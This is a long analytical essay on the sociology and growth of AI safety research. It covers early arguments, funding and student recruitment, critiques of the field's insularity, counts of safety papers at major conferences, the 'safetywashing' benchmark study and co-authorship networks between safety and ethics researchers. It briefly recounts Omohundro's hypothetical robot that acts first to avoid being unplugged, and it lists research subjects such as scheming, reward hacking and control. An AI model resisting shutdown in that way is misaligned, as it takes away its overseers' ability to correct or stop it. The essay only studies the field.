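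Much of the older argument was lost in the move to academic research. Omohundro's robot is dangerous because it foresees that people will unplug it, and acts first. The cleaning robot described by Amodei and colleagues does most of its harm through clumsiness, and they raise the problem of shutdown in a parenthesis. None of their five problems involves an intelligence explosion, and they thought such extreme scenarios led to imprecise speculation. Four years later, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reported that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk at length. They attributed this partly to the fact that computer scientists did not usually publish assessments of the harm new technologies might do.

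Later papers took up the restated version. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) applies all five problems to programs that researchers breed by simulated natural selection, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the cleaning robot to introduce safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* traces research on alignment, control and interpretability to the 2016 agenda. That probably gives one preprint too much credit, since MIRI had been writing about alignment for years and Amodei and colleagues cite some of its papers.

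*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, suggests which parts of the argument lasted. It sorted the papers into eight types of risk, of which the most common was noise and outliers in data and the rarest was undesirable behaviour. Its examples of undesirable behaviour include research on whether a system will accept correction and on agents that rewrite their own code, which were Omohundro's main subjects. However, the search covered words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so it caught many papers whose authors may not have known the argument about advanced AI. It also left out forum posts, where much of the work on correction appeared. The review is therefore better evidence of what is published as safety research in peer-reviewed venues than of what safety specialists do.

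Krueger's memories of this period suggest that other researchers tolerated concern about AI risk before they came to share it. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that this was cool and describe their own work on computer vision or some other topic. He says leading researchers' views ranged from "you're wasting your time", which he attributes to Andrew Ng, to "you're probably kind of wasting your time", which he attributes to Yoshua Bengio. These are his paraphrases, a decade later, of people he disagreed with. Bengio signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, so the description of him is out of date.

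### Meetings, centres and grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to meet people who worried about long-term risks. An open letter followed, which *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) summarises as saying that research on making AI robust and beneficial was important and timely. This committed its signatories to very little. A longer accompanying document on research priorities discussed systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks, and said that few researchers would confidently call the chance of building them negligible. Journalists took the list of signatories as a warning, though someone could have signed out of an interest in reliable software.

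Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for a worldwide research programme, so academics could seek money for safety research through an ordinary grant application. In January 2017 the institute held a second meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. The 2017 meeting produced 23 principles, one of which called for planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact of AI's risks, including existential ones. In two years the institute had moved from a letter that almost anyone could sign to a text that explicitly mentioned existential risk. Starting with an easy step is consistent with the threshold models in the previous section.

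Universities also set up research centres on the subject. Oxford had Bostrom's institute, and in 2012 the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn established the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. The European Research Council provided some public money through a large grant to Bostrom. Unlike a forum, a university centre can supervise doctoral students and give them a recognised affiliation.

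The first workshop on AI safety at a leading machine learning conference took place in 2016. According to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), such workshops had by then become regular events at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, though the field still had no independent conference.

### Recruiting students

The Anchorage Daily News reported in 2023 on how the subject took hold among students at Stanford. Paul Edwards, who had studied nuclear war and climate change for decades, helped develop a first-year class on human extinction in 2018. He expected students to worry about AI surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but found that some cared more about AI becoming as smart as humans and destroying them, an idea they had evidently met outside his class.

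Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, then gave Edwards and his teaching partner Steve Luby more than $1.5 million to start the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative. The foundation had made AI risk a priority in 2016. Its co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, wrote that the subject offered little status or money at the time. By 2023 the foundation had spent nearly half a billion dollars on bringing people into the field. About 20 campuses in the United States and Europe had AI safety groups, and a new fellowship offered the groups' undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for group expenses.

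Gabriel Mukobi started Stanford's group in 2022. He announced it with a drawing of a tree, in which students were the soil and the most promising of them moved up the trunk. He wrote that, to protect its reputation, the group would focus on students and avoid approaching AI professors who didn't share its outlook. By summer 2023, about 100 students had completed its discussion courses.

Mukobi at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. He then joined Stanford's effective altruism club and watched AI systems improve rapidly. Any of the four explanations in the previous section could partly account for his change of mind, and we can't tell from his story alone which ones do. The fellowship doesn't explain well how he first got involved, since he was already organising when it was new, but it may well have helped other students stay involved.

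Edwards and Luby taught the same class but reached different views. Luby found the arguments persuasive enough to rearrange his lessons. Edwards still ranked climate change above rogue AI, although ChatGPT convinced him that the subject deserved some attention. By then, a postdoctoral fellow was due to teach alignment as a regular Stanford computer science course, without student teachers.

### A community with its own standards

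Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues see this kind of recruitment as part of a larger problem. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of the online journal First Monday, they describe AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examine four of its activities: web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In their view, these activities reinforce one another, and moral convictions become hard to separate from factual claims.

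A student might read the argument on a forum, get advice from a careers organisation and a grant from a donor that both accept it, and post her results on the same forum. She could advance quite far without having to persuade anyone who initially doubted it.

Edwards noticed something similar at Stanford. Authors revised their forum posts in response to comments, which worked as a sort of peer review, but academic experts took no part. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* adds that writers need the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, the field's more selective discussion site, and that a job in alignment isn't enough. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities had given him for avoiding academic outlets: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and were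 busy.

Speed is a better reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, points out that even fast conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time when new models appear so often. But speed doesn't explain why the readers are so alike, since a preprint can reach sceptics as quickly as supporters.

The criticism also concerns money. Ahmed and colleagues began their study in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX was funding a large new fund for such causes. Some of the money let computer science professors skip a term's teaching to do research. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the professors treated it as just another grant and didn't ask what ideological project lay behind it. FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund closed. Ahmed had wondered whether the community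 might be gone within a year, but by 2024 it was larger than ever.

Ahmed and colleagues describe how this community works but say they don't examine parallel communities in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed than other young fields or than its critics. Several papers in the special issue had struggled to find a publisher, and their authors reviewed one another's work. Explaining where a belief came from doesn't show that it is false, but it does affect how much the believers' agreement counts as evidence, since people who shared a reading list and seminars, like signatories who followed one another, didn't form their judgments independently.

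Open Philanthropy paid for disagreement at least once. In 2023 it held an essay contest for considerations that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and it received 135 entries. Many foundations do less to invite disagreement. But the prize came from the funder whose views were in question, so an independent critic might want a different judge.

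### Patrons, outsiders and the move into companies

Defenders of the field reply that somebody has to pay for a new subject before it is respectable. The Rockefeller Foundation supported molecular biology in the 1930s, before most universities recognised it as a discipline, and helped fund the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson made a related argument in 2023, saying that AI risks received too little attention because people thought they were speculative, as they had thought pandemics were before the coronavirus. Public agencies still have limited interest in alignment research, according to Transformer, so most organisations in the field turn to private donors.

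The comparison holds for some of the work, such as experiments on reward hacking. Outsiders can check these, just as anyone with the equipment could check a molecular biologist's results, whoever had paid for them. But they can't yet check a forecast that a future system will escape control. Such forecasts depend more on assumptions that funders and researchers share, so the criticism by Ahmed and colleagues applies most strongly to them.

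A second reply is that the field has outgrown its founders and much of its later growth came from people with no ties to them. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), offers some support for this. Krueger says there that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". By late 2025 Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, was calling safety a "super, super hot topic" with no shortage of students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with alignment mentors, had risen about twentyfold in three years.

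This evidence is weaker than it looks because donors close to effective altruism pay for much of MATS, so even applicants from outside are entering the pipeline that Ahmed and colleagues describe. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into the area since January 2024. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the number of safety papers had grown since 2016 and suspected that the spread of deep learning partly explained the growth, but their search terms were too broad to show who wrote the papers or why. Comparing papers that acknowledge funding from these donors with papers that don't would be a better test.

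Universities have lost ground to companies and nonprofits. Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in 2024. Companies can offer access to the most advanced models and far better pay. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Companies also control what their researchers publish. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers room for research with no commercial use. A former colleague, who spoke to Transformer anonymously, describes a later process in which policy, legal and communications staff closely reviewed papers before release. Most of their comments concerned how a paper would look rather than whether it was right.

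## How much of AI research is now about safety

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a LessWrong post, is the most complete count of AI safety papers at the leading machine learning conferences. It covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the AI safety class, which covers work on frontier systems and on misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

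| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Random mistakes by the language model can't account for much of this rise. In 2019 it labelled only 9 of 2,701 papers as safety, so it wrongly included at most one paper in 300. At that rate, about 40 of the 999 papers it labelled as safety in 2026 would be mistakes. The error rate may have risen since 2019, though, because many more abstracts now use words like "alignment", whatever the paper is about.

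The 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS, which opens in Sydney on 6 December (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors already know which papers were accepted, and MCML (2026), a machine learning centre in Munich, lists 94 main-conference papers by its own researchers, but nobody seems to have sorted the full list by topic yet. In 2025 the main track accepted 5,290 papers, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). That was 43% of the year's total for the three conferences. If this year's NeurIPS is the same size and 6% of its papers concern safety, the 2026 share will fall to 7.6%. If 10% do, it will rise to 8.8%. A bigger change would be surprising, because the three conferences have had similar shares so far.

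The number of safety papers rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, from 101 to 370, while the conferences grew by about a third. Had their share stayed at the 2023 level, there would have been about 136 in 2024. Researchers submit papers months before a conference meets, so they probably did most of the work for the 2024 papers in 2023 and early 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the open letter calling for a pause in March 2023, and the statement on extinction risk in May 2023. Papers responding to the new systems and papers responding to the warnings would therefore have appeared at about the same time.

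Language models also gave researchers a lot to study. According to *Кнут, пряник и галлюцинации* (2026), a report on ICLR in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the conference accepted up to 100 papers directly about large language models in 2023 and 851 in 2026. ICLR more than tripled in size over those years, so their share of its papers rose from about 6% to 16%, or roughly 2.5-fold. Safety's share across the conferences rose about 5.5-fold. The popularity of language models probably explains a good part of the growth in safety papers, though probably not all of it. Reviewers may also have become friendlier to safety research, which would raise its share of accepted papers even if nobody submitted more.

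### Who wrote the papers

The LessWrong team then searched the full text of the safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It used a language model to check whether each match was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a confirmed link to at least one of them. These included 5 of 9 papers from 2019 and 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text the team could retrieve.

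The fall doesn't depend on the nine papers, which make a poor baseline. For all the years before 2026 combined, about a third of papers had a link, compared with 16% in 2026. The team estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations. Adding those back, and assuming that all 45 papers it couldn't retrieve had links, would raise the 2026 share to only about 21%. The choice of names on the list is a bigger worry, because the search doesn't count links to a new safety organisation that nobody added.

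By the team's count, the mentoring programme MATS led 48 of the papers, the Montreal research institute Mila 46 and Google DeepMind 42. The team applied looser rules to organisations other than companies, which inflated Mila's figure. Company researchers contributed to more papers than they led. Google DeepMind has an author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

Authors credit Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, far more than any other charitable funder. They credit the Long-Term Future Fund, which grew out of effective altruism, in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Open Philanthropy's share is still only about 5% of the total. Between 2019 and 2026, the yearly number of papers linked to grants or funded programmes rose by 145, while the number without such a link rose by 800. This suggests that grants and recruitment did not directly drive most of the growth.

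Many people with ordinary positions in machine learning seem to have taken up safety as a topic, but the count doesn't show why. Some may have been convinced by the funded papers, and others may have wanted a job at an AI company. The count doesn't follow individuals, so it can't distinguish a professor who switched to safety from a student who has never worked on anything else. Some researchers may have started to describe their existing work as safety, which would move their papers into the safety class without any change in the research. BlueDot, a nonprofit that trains people for AI safety work, funded the study, but the team has published its data and code, so sceptics can rerun the classification with different criteria.

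### How many papers concern catastrophe

The team also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects.

| Subject | What researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Train models to follow human preferences and intentions | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models withstand inputs designed to fool them | 298 |
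| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its weaknesses | 286 |
| Safeguards | Build filters and refusals against harmful use | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise systems on tasks that people can't easily check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test for abilities that could do serious harm | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watch a system for misbehaviour while it runs | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | Study risks from AI systems that interact | 45 |
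| Scheming and deception | Study whether models mislead people about their goals | 34 |
| Agent foundations | Develop theory about goal-directed systems | 27 |
| Policy and governance | Study rules and institutions for AI | 26 |
| Control | Limit the harm a disobedient model could do | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | Predict how AI will develop and plan for it | 8 |
| Model organisms | Build misbehaving models on purpose, to study them | 5 |
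| Biorisk | Study AI's role in biological threats | 3 |
| AI welfare | Ask whether AI systems have interests of their own | 2 |

The four largest subjects make up 73% of the papers, and even a company unconcerned about human extinction would have reason to fund all four. Alignment training turns a model that continues text into a product that follows instructions. Red-teaming finds faults before customers or criminals do, robustness research helps fix them, and interpretability can help engineers work out why a model failed.

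Dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming, agent foundations, control, strategy, model organisms and biorisk are more directly connected to catastrophe. Together they account for 141 papers, which is 6% of the safety papers and 0.25% of all papers the conferences accepted. Scalable oversight and monitoring matter most if AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. Including them brings the total to 358 papers, or 15% of the safety papers.

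Subject labels are only a rough guide to a paper's relevance to existential risk. An interpretability researcher may hope to catch a deceptive model before it does damage, while a paper on dangerous capabilities may be about ordinary cybercrime. The team left out a score for this relevance because language models judged it badly and people sometimes disagreed. Even an accurate score would not show what researchers believe about the risk.

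*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* gives a harsher verdict. Its author, a former quantitative trader about a month into the field, suspects that most of the nearly 4,000 papers in the post's database exist to advance academic careers and do little to lower the odds of catastrophe. The post has no measurement to support this. To build the database, the author started with about 350 safety papers, collected about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's model Claude read those it confidently classed as safety. This method favours insiders, since a newcomer who never cites the usual papers won't appear in the database.

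### Safetywashing

Safety specialists have questioned how much of this work improves safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, studied benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They asked whether a higher score on a safety benchmark mostly means that the model is more capable. The title is their term for presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety.

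They began with 26 chat models and a set of capability tests, including school mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They put the standardised scores in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so a single number per model can summarise most of the differences:

capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

PC₁, the first principal component, is the weighting of the tests that best separates the models. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They then ranked the models by this score and by their results on a safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, this is

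ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only in that two neighbours have swapped places, ρ is 0.9.

MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers suit people's preferences, had a correlation of 0.787 with capability. Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, had a correlation of 0.621. Ren and colleagues regard anything below 0.40 as low, and they note that capability tests correlate with one another at only 0.675 on average. That comparison overstates their case, since a test usually agrees better with a composite of many tests than with any single one. The 70.8% figure implies that a typical capability test correlates with the composite at about 0.84. MT-Bench is a little below that and Chatbot Arena is well below it, but both alignment tests still overlap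 heavily with capability.

*The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a summary on the Alignment Forum, reports that scores on around half the safety benchmarks correlated highly with models' general capability. The correlations were fairly low for tests of bias and of resistance to attacks that adapt to the model. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and on a test of knowledge that could help people build weapons. The summary recommends that safety researchers concentrate on problems like these, which greater capability won't solve.

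Defenders of alignment research reply that a system in an unfamiliar situation may keep its skills but pursue a different goal from the one its developers intended, and that greater skill then makes it more dangerous. Ren and colleagues answer that if such cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. This seems right, but it is a stronger criticism of the benchmarks than of the research. They concede in their summary that a high correlation might mean only that a test measures its intended property badly.

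Companies that can afford the most capable models can also afford more alignment training, which would produce a correlation even if the training worked as intended. But MT-Bench scores also had a correlation of 0.642 with capability among base models, which developers haven't yet trained to act as assistants, so alignment training can't fully explain the correlation. A reader of the forum summary separately argued that if models differ only slightly on a safety test, nobody can advertise the difference as progress, however closely it follows capability.

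The charge applies most clearly to the 457 papers on alignment training in the conference count. Without them, safety's share of all papers since 2019 would be 3.4% instead of 4.2%. Excluding them all would be too strict, since a correlation between benchmarks doesn't show that a particular paper contributed nothing to safety.

### Broader and narrower definitions

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a much wider definition. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. These articles averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles in general.

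ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes safety research as work to ensure that AI systems do their job "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". This normally includes robustness, explainability, alignment and bias. ETO would count the paper on hospital scanners by Ingrid, the invented researcher from the first section, as safety research, but the conference classification would probably put it under reliability. ETO would also count a paper on biased hiring software as safety research, while the conference classification and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* would put it under ethics.

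Some work on catastrophe falls outside even this definition. ETO normally leaves out research agendas, so it might not count *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It also excludes work on indirect effects, such as AI gradually destabilising governments. The numbers are also estimates. Staff labelled sample articles by hand and used them to pick simple rules, many based on keywords, whose flags were correct at least 74% of the time. They then trained a classifier on the labels those rules produced.

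In *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) searched the Scopus index for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords, and found 608 documents from 1995 to June 2025. The three counts give very different totals for the years up to 2023.

| Count | What qualifies as safety | Where | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, 2018–2023 | Reliable operation with few side effects, including bias and explainability | AI articles with English titles and abstracts | About 45,000 | About 2% |
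| *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, 2019–2023 | Frontier systems and misalignment | Three conferences | 215 | 0.9% |
| Azmi and colleagues, 2018–2023 | The phrase "AI safety" or "safe AI" | Scopus | 266 | Not given |

ETO's total is about 200 times the conference total, but its share is only about twice as large. ETO compares safety articles with all AI research, including a huge number of papers that apply AI to medicine, engineering and other fields and have little to do with safety.

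The definition also changes how fast the topic seems to grow. Suppose a broader definition added another 5% of conference papers every year, for work on robustness and fairness that was already common in 2019. Safety's share would then have grown 2.5-fold, from 5.3% in 2019 to 13.3% in 2026, instead of 25-fold. The published figures fit this pattern. ETO's yearly count roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, while the conference count rose elevenfold between 2019 and 2023.

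The Scopus count also jumped after 2023, from 86 documents that year to 198 in 2024, so the increase doesn't depend on one language model's judgement. For 2019, Azmi and colleagues found 31 documents, more than three times the conference count. Philosophers and authors at smaller meetings were already using the phrase before the subject became common at the main conferences. By 2024 the three conferences had 370 safety papers, nearly twice the Scopus total. Only 17 of the 608 documents came from NeurIPS proceedings, so most NeurIPS authors who work on safety probably don't use either phrase in their abstracts.

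### Workshops, forums and companies

The conference count leaves out workshop papers, forum posts, company reports and preprints that never reached a main conference. Much of the field's work appears only in these places, which may be one reason why research on control and model organisms looks so rare. NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for 2026. Several of the accepted workshops are on safety or closely related topics, including one on the safety and security of AI agents and another on verifying that agents are reliable.

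Company research is harder to count because so much of it is secret. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. Safety's share had risen at OpenAI and fallen at Anthropic, which surprised Finke, given Anthropic's reputation. A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts on a separate website that Finke hadn't searched. Another objected that the leading companies seldom publish research that makes their best models more capable, though many do release commercially useful safety work. A company could therefore double its unpublished capabilities work without changing the share Finke measured.

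Staff numbers avoid that problem, although outsiders have to estimate them from public information. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them.

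## Who works with and cites whom

Co-authorship and citation networks give some idea of who works with whom on AI safety and whether anyone outside the field reads the results, which a count of papers doesn't show. In a co-authorship network, the points are researchers, and two are linked if they have written a paper together. In a citation network, the points are papers, and two are linked if one cites the other.

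### What a link shows

Co-authors have usually worked on the same problem for months, so each has had a good chance to pick up the other's ideas. But if a fairness researcher and a safety researcher write a paper together, a co-authorship network doesn't show who influenced whom, or whether one of them only supplied a dataset. It also leaves out ideas that spread through talks, blog posts or conversations.

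A citation has a direction and a date. It shows that the later author knew of the earlier paper, though perhaps only from someone else's reference list. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* notes that citations in climate research probably range from attribution to critique to dismissal. Authors add other citations only because reviewers expect to see a famous name. Co-authorship is therefore better evidence of close contact, and citation is better evidence of how far a paper has spread, but neither shows what anyone believes.

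### Safety and ethics researchers

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller use co-authorship to measure how separate AI safety is from AI ethics. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or safety.

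Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias", and found at least one in 11,831 papers. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords matched 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. They therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts and discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. In a sample of 120 decisions, the model's decisions matched those of each of two human checkers more than 90% of the time.

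A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. The same rule applied to authors, based on the keywords in all their papers. The network included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them were mixed.

Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group. Suppose a network has ten links, of which five are between safety researchers, three are between ethics researchers, and two are between the fields. Overall homophily is 8/10, or 80%. Safety researchers have seven links, five of them with each other, so their homophily is 5/7, or 71%. For ethics researchers it is 3/5, or 60%. Both are below the overall figure because each link between the fields counts against both groups but only once in the total.

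Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. They compared the real network with two kinds of randomised network (null models). One kept every link but shuffled the labels among authors, while the other kept each author's number of links but changed whom they connected to. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either null model. The three percentages imply that about 55% of link ends belong to safety researchers, so random pairing would give overall homophily of about 51%.

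### How the labels affect the result

Measured homophily depends heavily on how the analyst classifies authors who write on both subjects. Suppose the analyst counts Noor, one such author in the ten-link network, as a safety researcher. She has both of the crossing links and one link to another safety researcher. If the analyst counts her as an ethics researcher instead, only that last link crosses, and homophily rises from 80% to 90%. If the analyst leaves her out, seven links remain, none of them cross, and homophily is 100%.

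Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who focus exclusively on one field, but that can't be right under their own definitions. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never share a paper, because any keyword in it would make at least one of them mixed. Homophily among pure authors would therefore be 100%. The published percentages fit a count that puts every author on one side or the other, so Roytburg and Miller must have assigned at least some mixed authors to a side, by a rule they don't explain.

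The labels could also inflate homophily because they come partly from the joint papers themselves. Suppose researchers don't care about a colleague's field. Each researcher writes two papers, and a coin toss decides whether a paper is about safety or ethics. If a researcher has one of each, another toss decides their label. Two people who share one paper then each have a 3/4 chance of getting that paper's label, so their labels match with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%. Two people who wrote both their papers together are even more likely to match. Shuffled labels would match only half the time, so a large network of this kind would show highly significant homophily even though nobody preferred their own side. A fairer test would label each person using only papers written without the co-author they are being compared with.

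Other errors make the two fields look more mixed than they are. The safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", for example, which could appear in almost any machine learning abstract. Some of the separation is probably real, since the fields have different conferences and funders, but 83.1% is a poor measure of its size. The same figure for two other neighbouring subjects, such as computer vision and robotics, would give a useful comparison. Many ethics researchers think that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but this disagreement may not explain the separation, because people in different departments seldom write papers together anyway.

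### The people who connect the two fields

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The top 1% of authors by number of links, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% lay on 88.1%. The paper's abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are for authors. Roytburg and Miller then removed the best-connected authors and repeated the measurement.

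| Authors removed | Overall homophily | Safety–ethics chains through the top 5% | Same, labels shuffled | Same, links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a small elite and would collapse without it. But when the labels are shuffled so that the two groups are random, the top 5% still carry 86.4% of the chains between them. This suggests that the concentration is mostly a feature of AI research as a whole, in which a few people have a great many co-authors. The share also falls faster in the rewired networks than in the real one, which is hard to reconcile with the real network being unusually fragile.

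The rise in homophily is better evidence of dependence on a few people. Removing 400 well-connected authors, about 9% of the network, raised homophily to 90.7%, so the share of links between the fields fell from 17% to 9%. These authors therefore have more than their share of such links. If researchers need several contacts before they take up a topic, as threshold models assume, losing a few of these people could matter.

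The gap between the fields is modest by another measure. Within five steps along the network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% when field labels are assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics can, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to reach a given safety researcher than another ethics researcher. Within seven steps, cross-field pairs differ from the average for same-field pairs by one percentage point, which is not statistically significant.

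### AI within research on global catastrophe

AI safety also overlaps with research on other possible catastrophes, such as pandemics and extreme climate change. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) analyses 3,437 documents that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", found in the open catalogue OpenAlex in July 2024. It links documents that cite the same sources, a method called bibliographic coupling. A shared source adds less to the strength of a link if many documents cite it, so one that 50 documents cite adds only 1/50.

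An algorithm then sorted the documents into clusters. The team members, all experienced in the field, voted to remove clusters on unrelated subjects, such as illnesses that threaten a patient's existence. They kept 1,105 documents in ten clusters. The AI cluster has the most papers, followed closely by climate change. Nuclear war doesn't have its own cluster. The AI cluster shares many references with a cluster called "Foundations", which contains the texts that defined existential risk. Many early writers on the subject, including Bostrom, were particularly interested in AI.

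Shared references don't imply agreement. The AI cluster also contains papers by people who think the risk is overstated, since critics of Bostrom have to cite him too.

A small group of authors wrote most of the documents in each of two clusters, Foundations and food security after a global disaster. Jehn and colleagues did not find this concentration in the AI cluster. Across the whole literature, authors in the United States and Britain contribute about 60% of publications, and many of the most prolific authors work at a few specialised institutes. Someone who reads twenty papers on the foundations of existential risk may therefore be hearing from far fewer than twenty independent people. The search also misses any technical paper on reward hacking that uses neither phrase.

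### Bold claims and thin support

Bareis and colleagues read the arguments in their 81 peer-reviewed articles instead of mapping the links between papers. At least two team members read each article, and the team found many confident claims with little support. One article argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Another suggests that language-based agents could cut the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues object that such numbers look precise and objective but rest on speculation. They also criticise authors who assume that AI will become conscious, and they found almost no discussion of chips, investment or politics. The philosopher David Thorstad is an exception, arguing that physical limits and falling research productivity make runaway growth in machine intelligence implausible.

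These criticisms seem fair for the articles the review quotes, but they don't all apply to the central argument about loss of control. Omohundro's chess robot needs a goal and the ability to plan, but not consciousness. The review also describes most weaknesses as common or rare without counting them, so readers can't tell how bad a typical article is.

Bareis and colleagues may have found so few critics partly because they required articles to focus mainly on existential risk. This rule excludes sceptics who dismiss the risk in a paragraph of a paper about policing or labour, and engineers who study one kind of failure without mentioning extinction. Bareis and colleagues also concede that critical voices seem to publish outside the two databases they searched. Their review is good evidence of weak arguments in some peer-reviewed articles, but not of the overall balance of academic opinion.

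Several of the 81 articles cite the same survey by Grace and colleagues for the estimate that human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. Repeated citation makes the estimate more familiar but adds no evidence for it.

### How citation can manufacture authority

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced a medical claim through all the English-language literature in the PubMed database. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in and injures the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim, with 675 citations among their statements.

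Four influential papers from a single laboratory reported evidence for the claim, and six papers reported evidence that weakened or refuted it. Three of the six came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to these ten papers.

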